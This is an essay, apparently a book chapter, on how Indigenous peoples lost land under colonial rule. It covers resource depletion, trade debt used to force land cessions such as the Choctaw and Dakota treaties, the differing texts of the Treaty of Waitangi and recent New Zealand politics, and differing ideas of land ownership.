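Historians usually explain what happened at the Cape by other factors: Dutch guns and horses, and a smallpox epidemic in 1713 that killed an estimated 30 percent of the Khoe. Green and Calumet Links have been testing these explanations by turning the Dutch company's daily registers from 1650 to 1795 into data. In *Collapse and persistence before 1713*, Green (2025) reports that mentions of violent conflict stayed very stable, although organised attacks gave way to raids, and that mentions of illness and death did not rise noticeably around 1713.

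These results are preliminary, and the registers contain only what company officials chose to write down. Still, if the Dutch had quickly crushed the Khoe, the registers should show them in fewer fights over time. The pattern fits a long struggle over pasture and cattle better than a sudden collapse, though it does not show whether the struggle over pasture or the one over cattle did more to end Khoe independence.

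### Beaver, deer and the end of the trade

Hunters could also lose their value to a company if the animals became scarce or the buyers lost interest. Between 1700 and 1763 the Hudson's Bay Company's posts took in 2.75 million beaver pelts, according to a book review in Commonplace. Nobody counted the living beaver, so *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (Carlos and Lewis, 1993) simulated their numbers around three of the posts.

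They used a standard equation for a population that people hunt:

change in population = aX − bX² − H

X is the number of beaver and H is the year's harvest. The constant a is the fastest rate at which the population can grow, and b sets how much that growth slows as the habitat fills up. Suppose a region can hold 100,000 beaver and a is 30 percent. With 50,000 beaver, the population grows by 7,500 a year, which is the largest harvest hunters could take indefinitely. With 25,000, it grows by only 5,625, so hunters who kept taking 7,500 a year would soon have no beaver left.

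Carlos and Lewis based the growth rate and the maximum population on modern studies of beaver, and inferred the harvests from the company's records. The simulated population fell around all three posts, and hunters took too many animals at Fort Albany and York Factory. Beaver numbers stayed near the level that allows the largest sustainable harvest until the 1730s, then fell to about half that level.

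The company's receipts show a similar decline. Fort Albany took in about 19,000 beaver skins a year from 1700 to 1720, nearly 23,000 a year in 1748 and 1749, and 3,600 in 1770. York Factory averaged 15,500 a year in the 1760s, less than half its 1720s average. Some of the missing furs may have gone to rival traders, so the receipts alone do not prove that the beaver were disappearing.

The main cause of the beaver's decline was a rise in price. A pelt sold in Britain for about 5 shillings in the 1710s and for more than 12 on average between 1746 and 1763. The higher price and French competition led the company to pay hunters more. They trapped more beaver and spent much of the extra income on luxuries such as cloth. Custom also made it hard to conserve the beaver. Outsiders could not trap on another group's territory for trade, but they could kill beaver there for food. This protected people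 from starvation, but a hunter who spared an animal might not benefit later. The competition that raised the prices paid to the Cree therefore also helped deplete the beaver.

Demand for beaver also fell in the nineteenth century, as silk replaced it in fashionable hats. Farther south, the deerskin trade depended on herds that settlers were killing off near the frontier.

A shrinking fur trade left a nation more exposed, but the nation lost its land only if others wanted it. The Cree, for example, did not lose their land as soon as the beaver declined. As Carlos and Lewis note, many northern nations signed treaties only in the decades after Canadian Confederation in 1867, about a century after Fort Albany's receipts collapsed.

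### The bison slaughter

Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, estimates that hunters killed the last 10 to 15 million bison on the Great Plains in little more than ten years. Removing the bison east of the Mississippi had taken over a century.

Plains nations had long sold bison robes and pemmican, a preserved mixture of dried meat, fat and berries. They also knew how to tan the hides, which took so much labour that European buyers had no profitable use for untreated ones. In 1871 tanners in England and Germany developed a commercial method of turning raw hides into leather. Anyone who could shoot and skin a bison could then supply the market, so buyers no longer needed the Plains nations. American hide hunters came to the Plains in large numbers, and in 1875 alone the United States shipped about a million hides to England and France.

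Taylor argues that the price of bison hides hardly fell as the supply grew, though a falling price would normally have slowed the killing, and that nothing kept additional hunters out. Treaties reserved the hunting to the Plains nations, but the United States did not enforce these rights. Some army commanders wanted the bison gone because they believed this would force the Plains nations onto reservations.

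Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, measured how the loss of the bison affected the nations that had depended on it. They first looked at height, a rough guide to childhood nutrition and health, using measurements of nearly 9,000 Native Americans that the anthropologist Franz Boas and his team recorded around the 1890s. They compared people born before and after the slaughter in bison-reliant nations, then checked whether heights had changed in the same way in nations that had never relied on bison.

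Before the slaughter, people in the bison nations were about 2.7 centimetres taller than those in the other nations. That advantage almost disappeared among those born afterwards. In the 1900 census, mothers from bison nations who were born after the slaughter began had a child survival rate about 16 percentage points lower. Men of working age were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation.

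From 1945 to 2019, income per person on the reservations of bison nations still averaged about 25 percent less than on other reservations, or roughly $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars. Differences in farmland, self-government and federal land policy did not explain the gap. Nations with better access to credit in the early years recovered more, probably because people needed money to move or to enter a new trade.

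The height results are the most convincing because they follow changes within the same nations, and heights in the two groups followed similar trends before 1870. The income results depend more on having accounted for every other important difference between nations. All these figures come from comparisons with other colonised peoples, so they measure only the additional harm from losing the bison.

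The slaughter left Plains nations almost unable to refuse a deal. By the early 1880s some communities were eating their horses, and some collected bison bones to sell for fertiliser. But the loss of the bison cannot explain all their land losses. Several nations had already ceded large tracts in treaties of the late 1860s, when the herds still fed them and the United States wanted a railway route. According to American Heritage's *Prelude To War*, by 1875 the army had subdued the Cheyennes, Kiowas and Comanches on the southern Plains, the bison there were gone, and settlers could move freely into land from central Kansas to central Texas.

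### When colonists wanted workers

Farmers and mine owners who wanted Indigenous peoples' land but also needed their labor had a reason to keep them nearby, though much less reason to leave them free.

Suppose that, in the example, the newcomers earn the 3 a year by hiring people whose work is worth 6 for wages of 3. If the newcomers conquer them, they can force them to do the same work for food that costs 1, under guards who cost another 1. Forced labour then earns 4 a year, or 80 in all. Conquest would bring in this 80 and land worth 100, for an average gain of 161 after the cost of the war. The newcomers therefore gain more by conquering the people and forcing them to work than by seizing the land and driving them away, which would bring 85, or by leaving them free, which would bring 60.

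By the time the Khoe came to work for the colonists, they had lost much of their power to refuse. *A Whole Ox for an Old Bread Knife?*, a conference paper on Dutch trade at the Cape, describes them increasingly selling their labour for European goods after losing their independence in the early eighteenth century. Green's findings cast doubt on whether they lost it that early. Whenever it happened, the colony's demand for workers gave some Khoe a livelihood but did not restore their herds or self-government.

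In the Andes, Spain made much heavier demands. From 1573 it required Indigenous communities across a large region to send about a seventh of their adult men, in rotation, to the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica. The system lasted until 1812. It depended on communities surviving so that they could keep sending men. Many did survive, but they remained under Spanish rule, and the miners suffered terribly.

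Demand for people's labour did not always protect even their lives. Spanish colonists in the Caribbean wanted the Taíno to mine gold and grow food, yet within about fifty years overwork, violence, hunger and disease had killed most of them. The colonists raided other islands for captives and imported enslaved Africans. As long as they could replace workers who died, they had little financial reason to keep workers alive.

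## How trade debt became land cessions

In a private letter of 27 February 1803, *To Governor William H. Harrison*, President Thomas Jefferson described how trade could help the United States obtain Indian land. He told Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, that game was disappearing and that Indians would have to take up farming. They would then need less forest and would sell some of it to equip their farms. To encourage this, the government would expand its trading houses and be glad to see influential Indians run into debt. Jefferson had noticed that when their debts grew too large to pay, they were willing to "lop them off by a cession of lands".

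Jefferson expected the Indians eventually to become American citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. He thought they could already see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them", and he wanted to seize the whole country of any tribe that went to war. He told Harrison to keep the letter secret, above all from the Indians. He was in a hurry because he expected France to occupy New Orleans and thought tribes hoping for French protection would stop selling land.

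Nine days earlier, Jefferson had called the same exchange "a coincidence of interests" in *To Benjamin Hawkins*, a letter to the American agent among the Creeks. He expected that Indians would have land to spare and want other goods, while settlers would have the goods and want land. This is the gains-from-trade argument, and Jefferson may well have believed it. But he also wrote that Georgia was pressing for Creek land between the Oconee and Ocmulgee rivers, and he begged Hawkins to get the Creeks to sell.

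Jefferson said nothing to Hawkins about debt, although debt weakens a nation's bargaining position. An indebted nation that refuses an offer for its land still owes the money, and its traders may stop supplying powder and cloth until someone pays. Without the debt, refusing would leave it no worse off than before.

### From a hunter's debt to a nation's

Traders normally advanced guns, powder and cloth on credit before the hunting season, and hunters paid in skins at the end of it. Suppose a hunter takes goods worth $100 each year and pays with 100 deerskins worth $1 each. If deer become scarce and the hunter brings in only 80 skins, $20 remains unpaid. After five such years the debt is $100, more than a season's skins are worth, even if the trader charges no interest. If the price of a skin also falls to 80 cents, 80 skins pay off only $64, and the debt grows by $36 a year.

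The trader could refuse further credit, but a hunter without gunpowder could never repay the old debt. Ordinarily the trader would have to write much of it off. The hunter could not sell the nation's territory to pay a personal debt, so the debt could lead to a cession only if the nation took responsibility for it.

Panton, Leslie and Company tried to bring this about. Scottish merchants founded the firm in 1783, and it traded from Pensacola, in Spanish Florida. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Panton, Leslie & Company*, the firm had almost no competition in the southeastern Indian trade by 1795, and for several years it took in about 250,000 deerskins a year at Pensacola. By 1800 its Indian customers owed it more than $200,000.

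In May 1803 John Forbes, one of the partners, asked a council of the Creek nation to settle its people's debts. His journal of the meeting appears with Braund's *Introduction* (2015). His claims included unpaid accounts and losses from a robbery of the firm's store at St Marks. The Creek leaders said the robbery had happened without the nation's consent, but they still appointed men to go through the towns and tell people to pay with hogs, cattle or whatever else they had. They also offered Forbes cedar, barrel staves and the roughly $4,000 the United States owed them that year.

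Forbes turned down the money and the wood. He said he never needed more than $600 worth of staves a year, and that the Creeks were rich because they had more land than they wanted. He had no use for the land, so he wanted them to sell it to the United States and pay him out of the proceeds, as they had already done to settle their debts at the American government's trading house.

The Creeks replied that he was trying to encroach on them. They admitted they were at fault over the debts but said they could not sell their lands. Doublehead, a Cherokee leader at the council, told Hawkins that the American plans for "civilization" reminded him of a man who holds out salt to tame his stock until he can trample on them. The Creeks, Cherokees, Choctaws and Chickasaws agreed to sell no more land without the consent of all four nations.

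Forbes was the creditor, so his journal is not a neutral record, but he had no reason to invent the Creeks' offers or their refusal. Those offers and that refusal show that a large debt did not by itself force a nation to sell land, and that the Creeks could have paid at least part of what they owed with something else.

### The government trading houses

Congress set up the first government trading houses, known as factories, in 1795 and closed the last in 1822. At each one, a salaried agent called the factor exchanged manufactured goods for skins, furs, beeswax and other products. The government wanted to win the friendship of Indian nations, protect them from dishonest private traders, and draw their trade away from British and Spanish firms.

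The factories were meant to break even. In *Indian Policy Under Thomas Jefferson*, Evans reports that transport and running costs still added between 66 and 100 percent to the price of goods, and that the system lost money anyway. Jefferson expanded it to thirteen factories. He told Harrison that private traders, who had to make a profit, would be unable to match the government's prices and would leave.

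Cheap goods helped the customers. But if the private traders left, the government would be the main supplier and creditor, as well as the only lawful buyer of the customers' land. A hunter who quarrelled with one private trader might find another, but a nation that owed money to the factory would have to deal with the same government over its supplies, its debts and the price of its land.

Evans shows that Jefferson had considered using debt to obtain land for months before he wrote the Harrison letter. In August 1802 he told Henry Dearborn, the secretary of war, that there was perhaps no more irresistible way of obtaining land than letting Indians get into debt. That December he proposed encouraging their leading men to borrow "beyond their individual means of paying". Jefferson was less open with Congress. In *Thomas Jefferson's Confidential Letter to Congress*, dated January 1803, he recommended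 more trading houses to overcome the tribes' growing refusal to sell land, but he described the comforts trade would bring them and left out the debts.

In June 1802 the Creeks had ceded land in a treaty that set aside $10,000 for debts to the government's factory. Forbes wanted them to make a similar sale for his firm's benefit.

It is harder to tell whether the factors then lent money to get land. In 1808 their superintendent told one of them to give credit only to "the principal chiefs of good character". Evans takes this as proof that the government carried out Jefferson's plan, since the chiefs were the people who could cede land. But a lender worried about losses might also restrict credit to prominent people with good reputations. The factories' accounts would be better evidence, especially if they showed that factors lent chiefs far more than the chiefs could repay, and did so most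 often where the government wanted land.

### The Choctaw and Chickasaw treaties of 1805

According to Clan Forbes, the firm claimed in 1803 that the Creeks owed it $113,512, the Choctaws $46,091, the Chickasaws $11,178 and the Cherokees $2,358. The firm asked the United States to let the nations pay it directly in land. According to the American Local History Network's *History of Mississippi*, the government refused but was willing to buy the land itself, with the money going to the traders.

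The Chickasaws sold first, ceding about 2.25 million acres in July 1805. Chickasaw.tv's *A deal struck with the federal government* recounts that when American officials asked for land that year, leaders George Colbert and Chinnubbee said they had none to sell. The American agent then brought up Chickasaw debts of more than $20,000 to trading companies. The *Treaty with the Chickasaws* gives their "heavy debts" as one of the reasons for the cession.

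The Choctaws asked the United States to buy land from them so that they could pay their merchants. Jefferson explained in his 1808 *Special Message* to the Senate that he had turned down the first tracts they offered because he wanted land on the Mississippi. Their creditors kept pressing them, and he sent commissioners to buy land there. The chiefs refused to sell the Mississippi land because their people were strongly attached to it, and offered a large tract farther south instead. The two sides signed *A Treaty of Limits* in November 1805.

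| | Chickasaw treaty | Choctaw treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Land ceded | About 2.25 million acres | 5 to 6 million acres |
| Main payment | $20,000 | $50,500 |
| Share for creditors | Not specified | $48,000, including damage claims |
| Yearly payment to the nation | None | $3,000 in goods |
| Separate payments to leaders | $2,000, plus $100 a year | $1,500, plus $450 a year |
| Main payment per acre | 0.9 cents | 0.8 to 1.0 cents |

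The Choctaw nation kept none of the main payment of $50,500. Of this, 95 percent was for the traders and for people whose livestock or other property Choctaws had damaged. The remaining $2,500 went to John Pitchlynn, the American interpreter, for his losses and as a mark of the nation's esteem. Choctaws who owed money benefited from having their debts paid, but those who owed nothing gave up their share of the land too.

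The nation also received $3,000 a year indefinitely in return for the cession, which is worth $60,000 at 5 percent interest. If that is added to the main payment, the $48,000 for creditors and damage claims was about 43 percent of the total. The division of the Chickasaw payment between debts and other uses is less certain, because Chickasaw.tv describes the whole $20,000 as debt repayment, while the treaty provided it both for debts and for the use of the nation.

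Debt probably did more to make the two nations sell their land than to lower the price, and there is no clear sign that it lowered the price at all. Evans quotes a January 1805 report in which Dearborn put the average price of recent purchases at just under one cent an acre, excluding one very cheap cession by the Sacs and Foxes. The main payments in the two debt treaties were similar, and the Choctaws also got an annuity. Access Genealogy's *Jefferson, Mixed Bloods and Frontier Defense* reproduces a speech in which Jefferson told a Choctaw delegation that the United States had never paid so much for Indian land.

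All these prices were low compared with the American land market, where the government charged at least $2 an acre. Access Genealogy also reports that Dearborn proposed valuing Choctaw land at fifty times the yearly value of the skins it produced. At 5 percent interest, twenty times that value would have replaced the hunting income permanently, so the formula was generous to people who expected to go on hunting, but it left out what the land was worth to farmers. The disappearance of deer would also have lowered the price while making the debts harder to pay.

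Jefferson left the Choctaw treaty unratified for two years because it did not cede the land he wanted. He sent it to the Senate in January 1808, when foreign tensions had made a settled militia on the southern frontier more useful, and noted that the Choctaws and their creditors were still anxious to sell. The delay makes it hard to argue that he arranged the whole transaction. But he also wrote that he preferred to wait for offers so that Indians would stop thinking that the United States was "constantly forming designs on their lands", and he could wait because creditors were pressing the Choctaws.

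### Why traders came to favour cessions

A trader with a profitable business had reason to oppose land sales that would drive away the hunters. The founders of Panton, Leslie and Company used their influence against American expansion and urged Indian nations to resist it. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, newer partners were less hostile to the United States and pressed the nations to sell land, hoping to collect the nations' debts.

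Suppose a trader makes a profit of $2,000 a year from a nation that owes him $20,000. At 5 percent interest, the future trade is worth $40,000, so he loses by supporting a cession that pays the debt but ends the trade. If game becomes scarce and his profit falls to $500 a year, the future trade is worth only $10,000, and he gains by supporting the cession. So as the trade declined, the people who had the strongest commercial reason to keep a nation on its land could begin to advocate selling it.

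Traders could also lend more freely once they knew that treaties might pay their customers' debts. An 1837 treaty with the Dakota, a people of the upper Mississippi, included $90,000 to pay such debts. When the United States set out to buy most of southern Minnesota in 1851, traders had good reason to expect a share of the money.

### The Dakota traders' papers

The four eastern divisions of the Dakota signed two treaties in the summer of 1851, at Traverse des Sioux and Mendota. They ceded roughly 24 million acres for $3,075,000, or about 13 cents an acre. The government kept $2.52 million of this permanently and promised to pay 5 percent interest on it for fifty years. It set aside another $495,000 for the chiefs to settle their people's affairs and pay for the move to a reservation.

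At Traverse des Sioux, the chiefs signed two copies of the treaty and then, at a nearby barrel, a third document that traders had prepared. This "traders' paper" pledged about $210,000 to the traders and more money to relatives of mixed ancestry. Nobody had read it aloud and explained it in the council. Many signers later said they had thought it was another copy of the treaty, while the traders maintained that the chiefs knew what they were signing.

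The treaty had left the chiefs to decide in open council how to distribute the money. In 1852 many of them asked that the money go directly to the Dakota so that they could examine the traders' claims themselves. Alexander Ramsey, the territorial governor who had helped negotiate the treaties, refused. He also ordered the arrest of Red Iron, a leading opponent of the payments to the traders. Most of the money went to the traders. The Senate later investigated Ramsey and cleared him of wrongdoing.

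Even if every debt was genuine, the traders had avoided proving each one to the people who owed it. The main text of the Choctaw treaty had at least stated that the money was for creditors. At Traverse des Sioux, the chiefs could agree to the published terms without realising how much of the cash they would never receive.

In 1858 the Dakota ceded the half of their reservation north of the Minnesota River, and traders' claims again took much of the payment. By the summer of 1862 crops had failed, the annuity was late, and traders were refusing to give hungry families more food on credit. Some of the Dakota went to war that August. The United States defeated them, hanged 38 men in December and expelled most of the Dakota from Minnesota the following year. Debt was only one cause of the war, along with hunger, the loss of land and the late annuity. But the traders' papers were a lasting grievance,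 and the traders' claims had left Dakota families with less money to live on when their crops failed.

### Survey and court costs in New Zealand

In New Zealand, Māori could go into debt proving that they owned their land. From 1865 the Native Land Court converted customary ownership into titles that colonial law recognised. Māori needed these titles to sell or lease land legally to settlers. They usually had to pay for a survey and court fees, and many spent weeks in a distant town waiting for a hearing, buying food and lodging on credit.

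One claimant could start a case, and others with rights in the same land might lose them if they did not appear in court. A family could therefore run up debts defending land it had never wanted to sell. Surveyors could secure their bills against the land, and storekeepers and land buyers advanced goods or money before the owners had a title.

Suppose a group owns 500 acres worth £1 an acre. If the survey costs £60 and the hearing £40, the owners may have to sell 100 acres to get title to the remaining 400. If they later divide the land among themselves, they may need more surveys and hearings. Many of these costs do not fall in proportion to area, so they take a larger share of a small block than of a large one.

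Other debts added to the pressure. When settlers bought the Heretaunga block in Hawke's Bay in 1870, they deducted the Māori owners' debts to storekeepers from the price.

The colonial parliament designed this system of land titles partly to open Māori land to settlers. One stated aim of the Native Lands Act of 1865 was "to encourage the extinction of such proprietary customs". Some Māori wanted legal title so that they could lease land or borrow against it, and surveys would have cost money under any system. But the government could have paid for the surveys itself or held hearings closer to the land.

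### Design and ordinary credit

Jefferson's letters show that he wanted to use debt to obtain land, but not that his policy created the debts behind the 1805 treaties. Panton, Leslie and Company, a British firm with Spanish backing, had lent most of that money before he became president in 1801. The firm wanted deerskins and loyal customers. Scarcer game and unpaid accounts are enough to explain why the debts kept growing.

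Debt also led to land cessions when the American government was not the buyer. According to Florida Memory's *John G. Forbes et. al. Vs. The Apalachicola Land Company*, Creeks and Seminoles ceded about 1.2 million acres in Spanish Florida to Forbes's company between 1804 and 1811 to settle what they owed. A merchant whose trade was failing and who was owed a large debt had reason to ask for land even without a plan like Jefferson's.

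The evidence that the government acted deliberately is much stronger for what happened once the debts existed. Evans reports that in April 1803 Dearborn offered to take over the Choctaw debt if the nation would cede land between the Mississippi and the Big Black River. He wrote that nothing but land on the Mississippi would tempt the government to get involved. The government was therefore using the debt to seek a particular piece of territory two years before the Choctaws signed. In the Chickasaw negotiation, the agent raised the debts after the leaders had refused to sell, which also suggests that the government used debt deliberately to obtain land.

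It is less clear how much land the United States gained only because of these debts. By Evans's count, it had acquired roughly 95 million acres from Indian nations by the end of Jefferson's presidency, and the two 1805 treaties account for less than a tenth of that. The Creeks, who owed Forbes's firm the most, refused to sell in 1803, while the Cherokees, who owed it the least, ceded a large tract in October 1805. Four nations are too few to establish how much the debts mattered, and some also owed money elsewhere, but the size of a nation's debt to the firm clearly did not determine whether it sold.

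The decisive step in most of these cases was making a whole people pay what some of its members owed. Under ordinary commercial credit, a shopkeeper in an American town could sue customers who failed to pay but could not make the town sell its common land. Forbes needed the Creek council to accept responsibility for debts that only some Creeks had incurred, and the United States was willing to buy land from nations that accepted such responsibility.

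## Mistranslation and different ideas of land

The Dakota chiefs who signed the traders' paper in 1851 had not heard anyone read it aloud. In many other negotiations, the two sides talked for days through interpreters and still understood the agreement differently. Sometimes the translator chose a word with the wrong meaning. Sometimes one people had no practice like the one the other proposed, such as selling land permanently to someone who would then keep the sellers off it. And sometimes the written document left out a promise that a negotiator had made aloud.

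A better translator could have corrected a wrong word, but would have needed a long explanation to convey an unfamiliar idea. To guard against a promise being left out of the document, a chief had to bring someone who could read it and insist on changes.

### The two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

Britain treated New Zealand as independent in the 1830s. In 1834, a British warship fired a 21-gun salute to mark the choice of the country's first national flag, according to *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti* (2014) by the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown. The following year, a group of northern rangatira (chiefs) signed a declaration of independence.

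By 1840 more British people were moving to New Zealand, and a private company was planning a colony there. Britain sent Captain William Hobson to set up a government but told him to get Māori consent first, as the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* explains. Hobson and two officials drafted a treaty in English, and the missionary Henry Williams and his son translated it into Māori overnight.

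Between 43 and 46 rangatira signed at Waitangi on 6 February 1840, and by the end of the year more than 500 Māori had signed around the country. Only 39 rangatira signed a sheet in English, so more than nine in ten signers signed the Māori text. Hugh Kawharu's *Translation of the te reo Māori text* (1989) translates that text back into English as its signers would have understood it.

| Article | Māori text, in Kawharu's translation | English text |
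|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chiefs give the Queen "the complete government" (*kāwanatanga*) over their land | The chiefs cede sovereignty |
| 2, on what Māori keep | The Queen protects the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" (*tino rangatiratanga*) over lands, villages and treasures | The Queen guarantees undisturbed possession of lands, forests and fisheries for as long as Māori wish to keep them |
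| 2, on land sales | The chiefs will sell land to the Queen's agent at a price both sides accept | The Crown has the exclusive right of preemption |
| 3 | The people receive the Queen's protection and the same rights and duties as the people of England | The people receive royal protection and full citizenship |

*Kāwanatanga* came from *kāwana*, a borrowing of the English "governor". Māori knew the word from the New Testament, where Pontius Pilate is a governor, and from the governor of New South Wales. Both men served a distant ruler, and a chief could not tell from the word that he would lose his own authority. But the word did suggest real power, because Pilate ordered an execution and some chiefs had visited Sydney and seen what a governor could do.

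Article 2 widened the difference between the English and Māori texts. Kawharu thinks a chief would have taken *tino rangatiratanga* to mean complete control according to Māori custom. The English version of the article protects property, while the Māori version also protects authority. A chief who heard only the Māori text could reasonably conclude that he was keeping much of what he gave up in the English one.

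Stronger words than *kāwanatanga* were available. According to Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*, some historians think *mana* (authority) or *tino rangatiratanga* itself would have been a better translation of "sovereignty". Henry Williams had also translated the 1835 declaration, using *kingitanga* and *mana* for "sovereign power and authority" and *kāwanatanga* only for the functions of government. He may have avoided *mana* in 1840 because he doubted any chief would sign it away, or he may have been in a hurry. The historian Ruth Ross, whose 1972 article drew attention to the Māori text, called the treaty "hastily and inexpertly drawn up".

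Kawharu doubts that any translation of "sovereignty" would have worked, because nothing in the signers' experience or culture corresponded to it. NZHistory, a government website, similarly points out that chiefs had authority over their own areas but nobody ruled the whole country. Kawharu's view is hard to accept in full, because the signers of the 1835 declaration said that nobody else could make law in their territories except under their authority. They evidently understood the power to make law, even if they had never seen a chief give it to a foreign monarch.

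The two texts also differed on land sales. In the English text, the Crown became the only lawful buyer, like the United States government under American law. In the Māori text, the chiefs agreed to sell to the Queen's agent, but the wording did not clearly rule out other buyers, so a chief could have understood the Crown to be just one more buyer.

### What the chiefs agreed to in February 1840

On the day before the signing at Waitangi, the British read the Māori text aloud to the chiefs and explained it. *Māori- and English-language versions*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia, suggests that such discussions may have mattered more than the exact wording. The discussions were central to the Waitangi Tribunal's conclusion that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 did not cede sovereignty (*Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840*, 2014).

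The Tribunal accepted that Britain had meant to acquire sovereignty. But Hobson and his agents told the chiefs that the governor would control British subjects and so protect Māori. The chiefs asked for assurances that he would be their equal. The Tribunal held that Britain, having drafted and explained the treaty, had to make its intentions absolutely clear. The agreement therefore consisted of what the chiefs had heard and accepted. They had agreed to share power, and the two sides would work out case by case who had authority where their populations mixed.

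The NZ Herald points out that this reversed the Tribunal's earlier reports. The finding applies only to the three signings in the north that February, by about 115 chiefs. The Tribunal did not say how or when the Crown acquired the sovereignty it now exercises. Christopher Finlayson, the attorney-general at the time, replied that the Crown had sovereignty and the report did not change that.

The historian Paul Moon called the finding "manifestly wrong". Its critics can point to the speeches at Waitangi, which the missionary William Colenso wrote down. A chief named Te Kēmara objected that the governor would be high up while he would be low, "a worm, a crawler", so he understood that a governor might rank above him. Yet he signed the next day, so either he had accepted a lower rank or he believed the British had promised him an equal one.

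Colenso feared that Māori did not understand what they were signing, according to Te Papa, the national museum. He told Hobson so at the signing, and Hobson answered that he had done all he could to explain the treaty. On the whole, the evidence shows more clearly what the British failed to explain than what each of more than a hundred chiefs believed.

### The Treaty Principles Bill and its aftermath

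Because the two texts differ, New Zealand's laws have often referred to "the principles" of the Treaty rather than the wording of either text. In 2024 the ACT party, a junior member of the governing coalition, tried to have Parliament define those principles. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that ACT had won 8.6 percent of the vote and that its leader, David Seymour, said he wanted certainty and a public debate.

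The bill had three principles:

1. The government has full power to govern, and Parliament has full power to make laws.
2. The Crown recognises the rights that Māori tribes had in 1840. Where these differ from everyone else's rights, they count only if a Treaty settlement provides for them.
3. Everyone is equal before the law.

The first principle follows the English version of article 1. The second would have left much less of *tino rangatiratanga* than the Māori version of article 2 promises. Many people who spoke against the bill at the committee hearings cited the Tribunal's 2014 finding. The committee received more than 300,000 written submissions, about 90 percent of which opposed the bill.

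ACT's partners, National and New Zealand First, had agreed to support the bill only through its first reading. Parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11 on 10 April 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *A Treaty Principles Bill*.

A separate review of Treaty clauses in existing laws, which New Zealand First had secured in its own coalition agreement with National, went further. In the National Party's *Ensuring Treaty references are consistent* (2026), the justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, announced changes to 19 laws. The government would repeal seven references to the Treaty's principles and make two others more specific. Under ten other laws, officials would only have to "take into account" the Treaty, even where the law now requires them to "give effect to" it. Goldsmith argued that the current mixture of phrases makes the law unpredictable.

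The government also wants laws to name both the Treaty of Waitangi and te Tiriti o Waitangi, its Māori name. For example, the Waitangi Tribunal (2026) describes a plan to replace the education act's reference to te Tiriti with a reference to both texts. The change would put the cession of sovereignty in the English text beside the promise of chieftainship in the Māori one.

In July 2026 the Waitangi Tribunal found that the cabinet had breached Treaty principles by approving the changes without meaningful discussion with Māori or enough evidence that the changes were needed. It recommended an immediate pause, but the government refused (Te Ao Māori News, *Government rejects tribunal call to halt treaty clause review*, 2026). By September there were three new bills on Treaty references, according to Tukaki's *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (2026), and ACT had announced a plan to end the Tribunal.

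The November election left all this uncertain. The three coalition parties won 65 of the 130 seats and would need the support of Opportunity, a centrist party, to govern (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*).

### Rights to use land and rights to own it

In July 1636 William Pynchon and two partners bought land at Agawam, now Springfield, Massachusetts. They paid 18 fathoms of wampum and 18 each of coats, hatchets, hoes and knives. The deed transferred the land "for ever", but the sellers kept their planted fields and the right to fish, hunt deer and gather nuts and acorns. The buyers also promised to pay for any corn their cattle spoiled.

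Under English law, the full owner of a field could keep everyone else off it and leave it to heirs. In southern New England, Native families more often held rights to particular uses. A family might have the right to plant a field for as long as it farmed there, while other people hunted on the same ground in winter. When the soil wore out, the village moved. According to Foner's summary of Banner, there was no market in land before Europeans came, and "individuals owned rights to use land, not the land itself".

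If the sellers at Agawam thought in these terms, they may have believed they were letting the English use the land alongside the people who already did. William Cronon argues in *Changes in the Land* (1983) that many early sellers believed this, while the buyers thought they had bought everything the deed did not expressly reserve.

Such a misunderstanding could make a voluntary sale harmful. Suppose land is worth 80 to its holders, and sharing it with newcomers would reduce that value by 20. The holders would gladly accept 30 to share it. If the buyers then fence the land and keep them out, the holders have lost 80 and received 30, which leaves them 50 worse off even though both sides signed willingly and nobody made a threat.

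The difference between the two systems is easy to exaggerate. Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, wrote in 1643 that the Native people there were very exact about the boundaries of their lands. He had also known them to sell small pieces of ground to one another, which contradicts Banner's view that there was no market. The English had use rights too. Villagers in England grazed animals and gathered wood on land that belonged to someone else, and colonial towns kept common pastures. An English lawyer would have easily understood the hunting and gathering rights in the Agawam deed.

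Banner thinks any confusion must have been brief. English settlers built fences and let loose cattle and pigs, which ate their Native neighbours' crops, so people could soon see what a sale meant and warn others. A nation that kept selling for decades presumably understood this. In a review of *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, James Oberly (2006) writes that Banner finds most seventeenth-century sales fair and believes they benefited both parties, but admits there are hard questions about fraud, price and who had the authority to sell.

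Foner objects that Banner never explores what the difference between use rights and ownership meant in practice. Oberly adds that the book contains little about what the tribes thought of property. That gap is hard to fill because settlers wrote nearly all the deeds, which are better evidence of what the buyers wanted than of what the sellers understood.

By the 1670s the complaints had changed. In 1675, just before a war that devastated New England, the Wampanoag leader Metacom and his advisers met John Easton, the deputy governor of Rhode Island. Easton recorded their complaint that when their leaders sold land, the English would claim more than the sellers had agreed to and treat the written deed as proof against them. They also complained that English cattle strayed onto land they had not sold. They understood what a sale was, but objected that the buyers wrote the record and decided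 what it meant.

Misunderstanding must have ended at different times in different places. A nation that had lived beside English farms for forty years knew more about what the English meant by a sale than a nation meeting its first buyer. Near the coast, misunderstanding seems to have lasted a generation at most, and probably less, so later losses of land there need another explanation.

### Spoken promises in Canada

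Canada made eleven Numbered Treaties with First Nations between 1871 and 1921, covering most of the land between northern Ontario and the Rocky Mountains and much of the north. In the written texts, the nations "cede, release, surrender" their land in return for reserves, annual payments and other benefits.

In 1871, during the talks for the first two treaties, the government's commissioners promised farm animals, tools and clothing that did not appear in the texts. The First Nations complained for four years, and in 1875 Canada agreed to add these "outside promises" and raised the annuity from $3 to $5 a person. This is the clearest example of a promise left out of a treaty, because the government admitted the omission.

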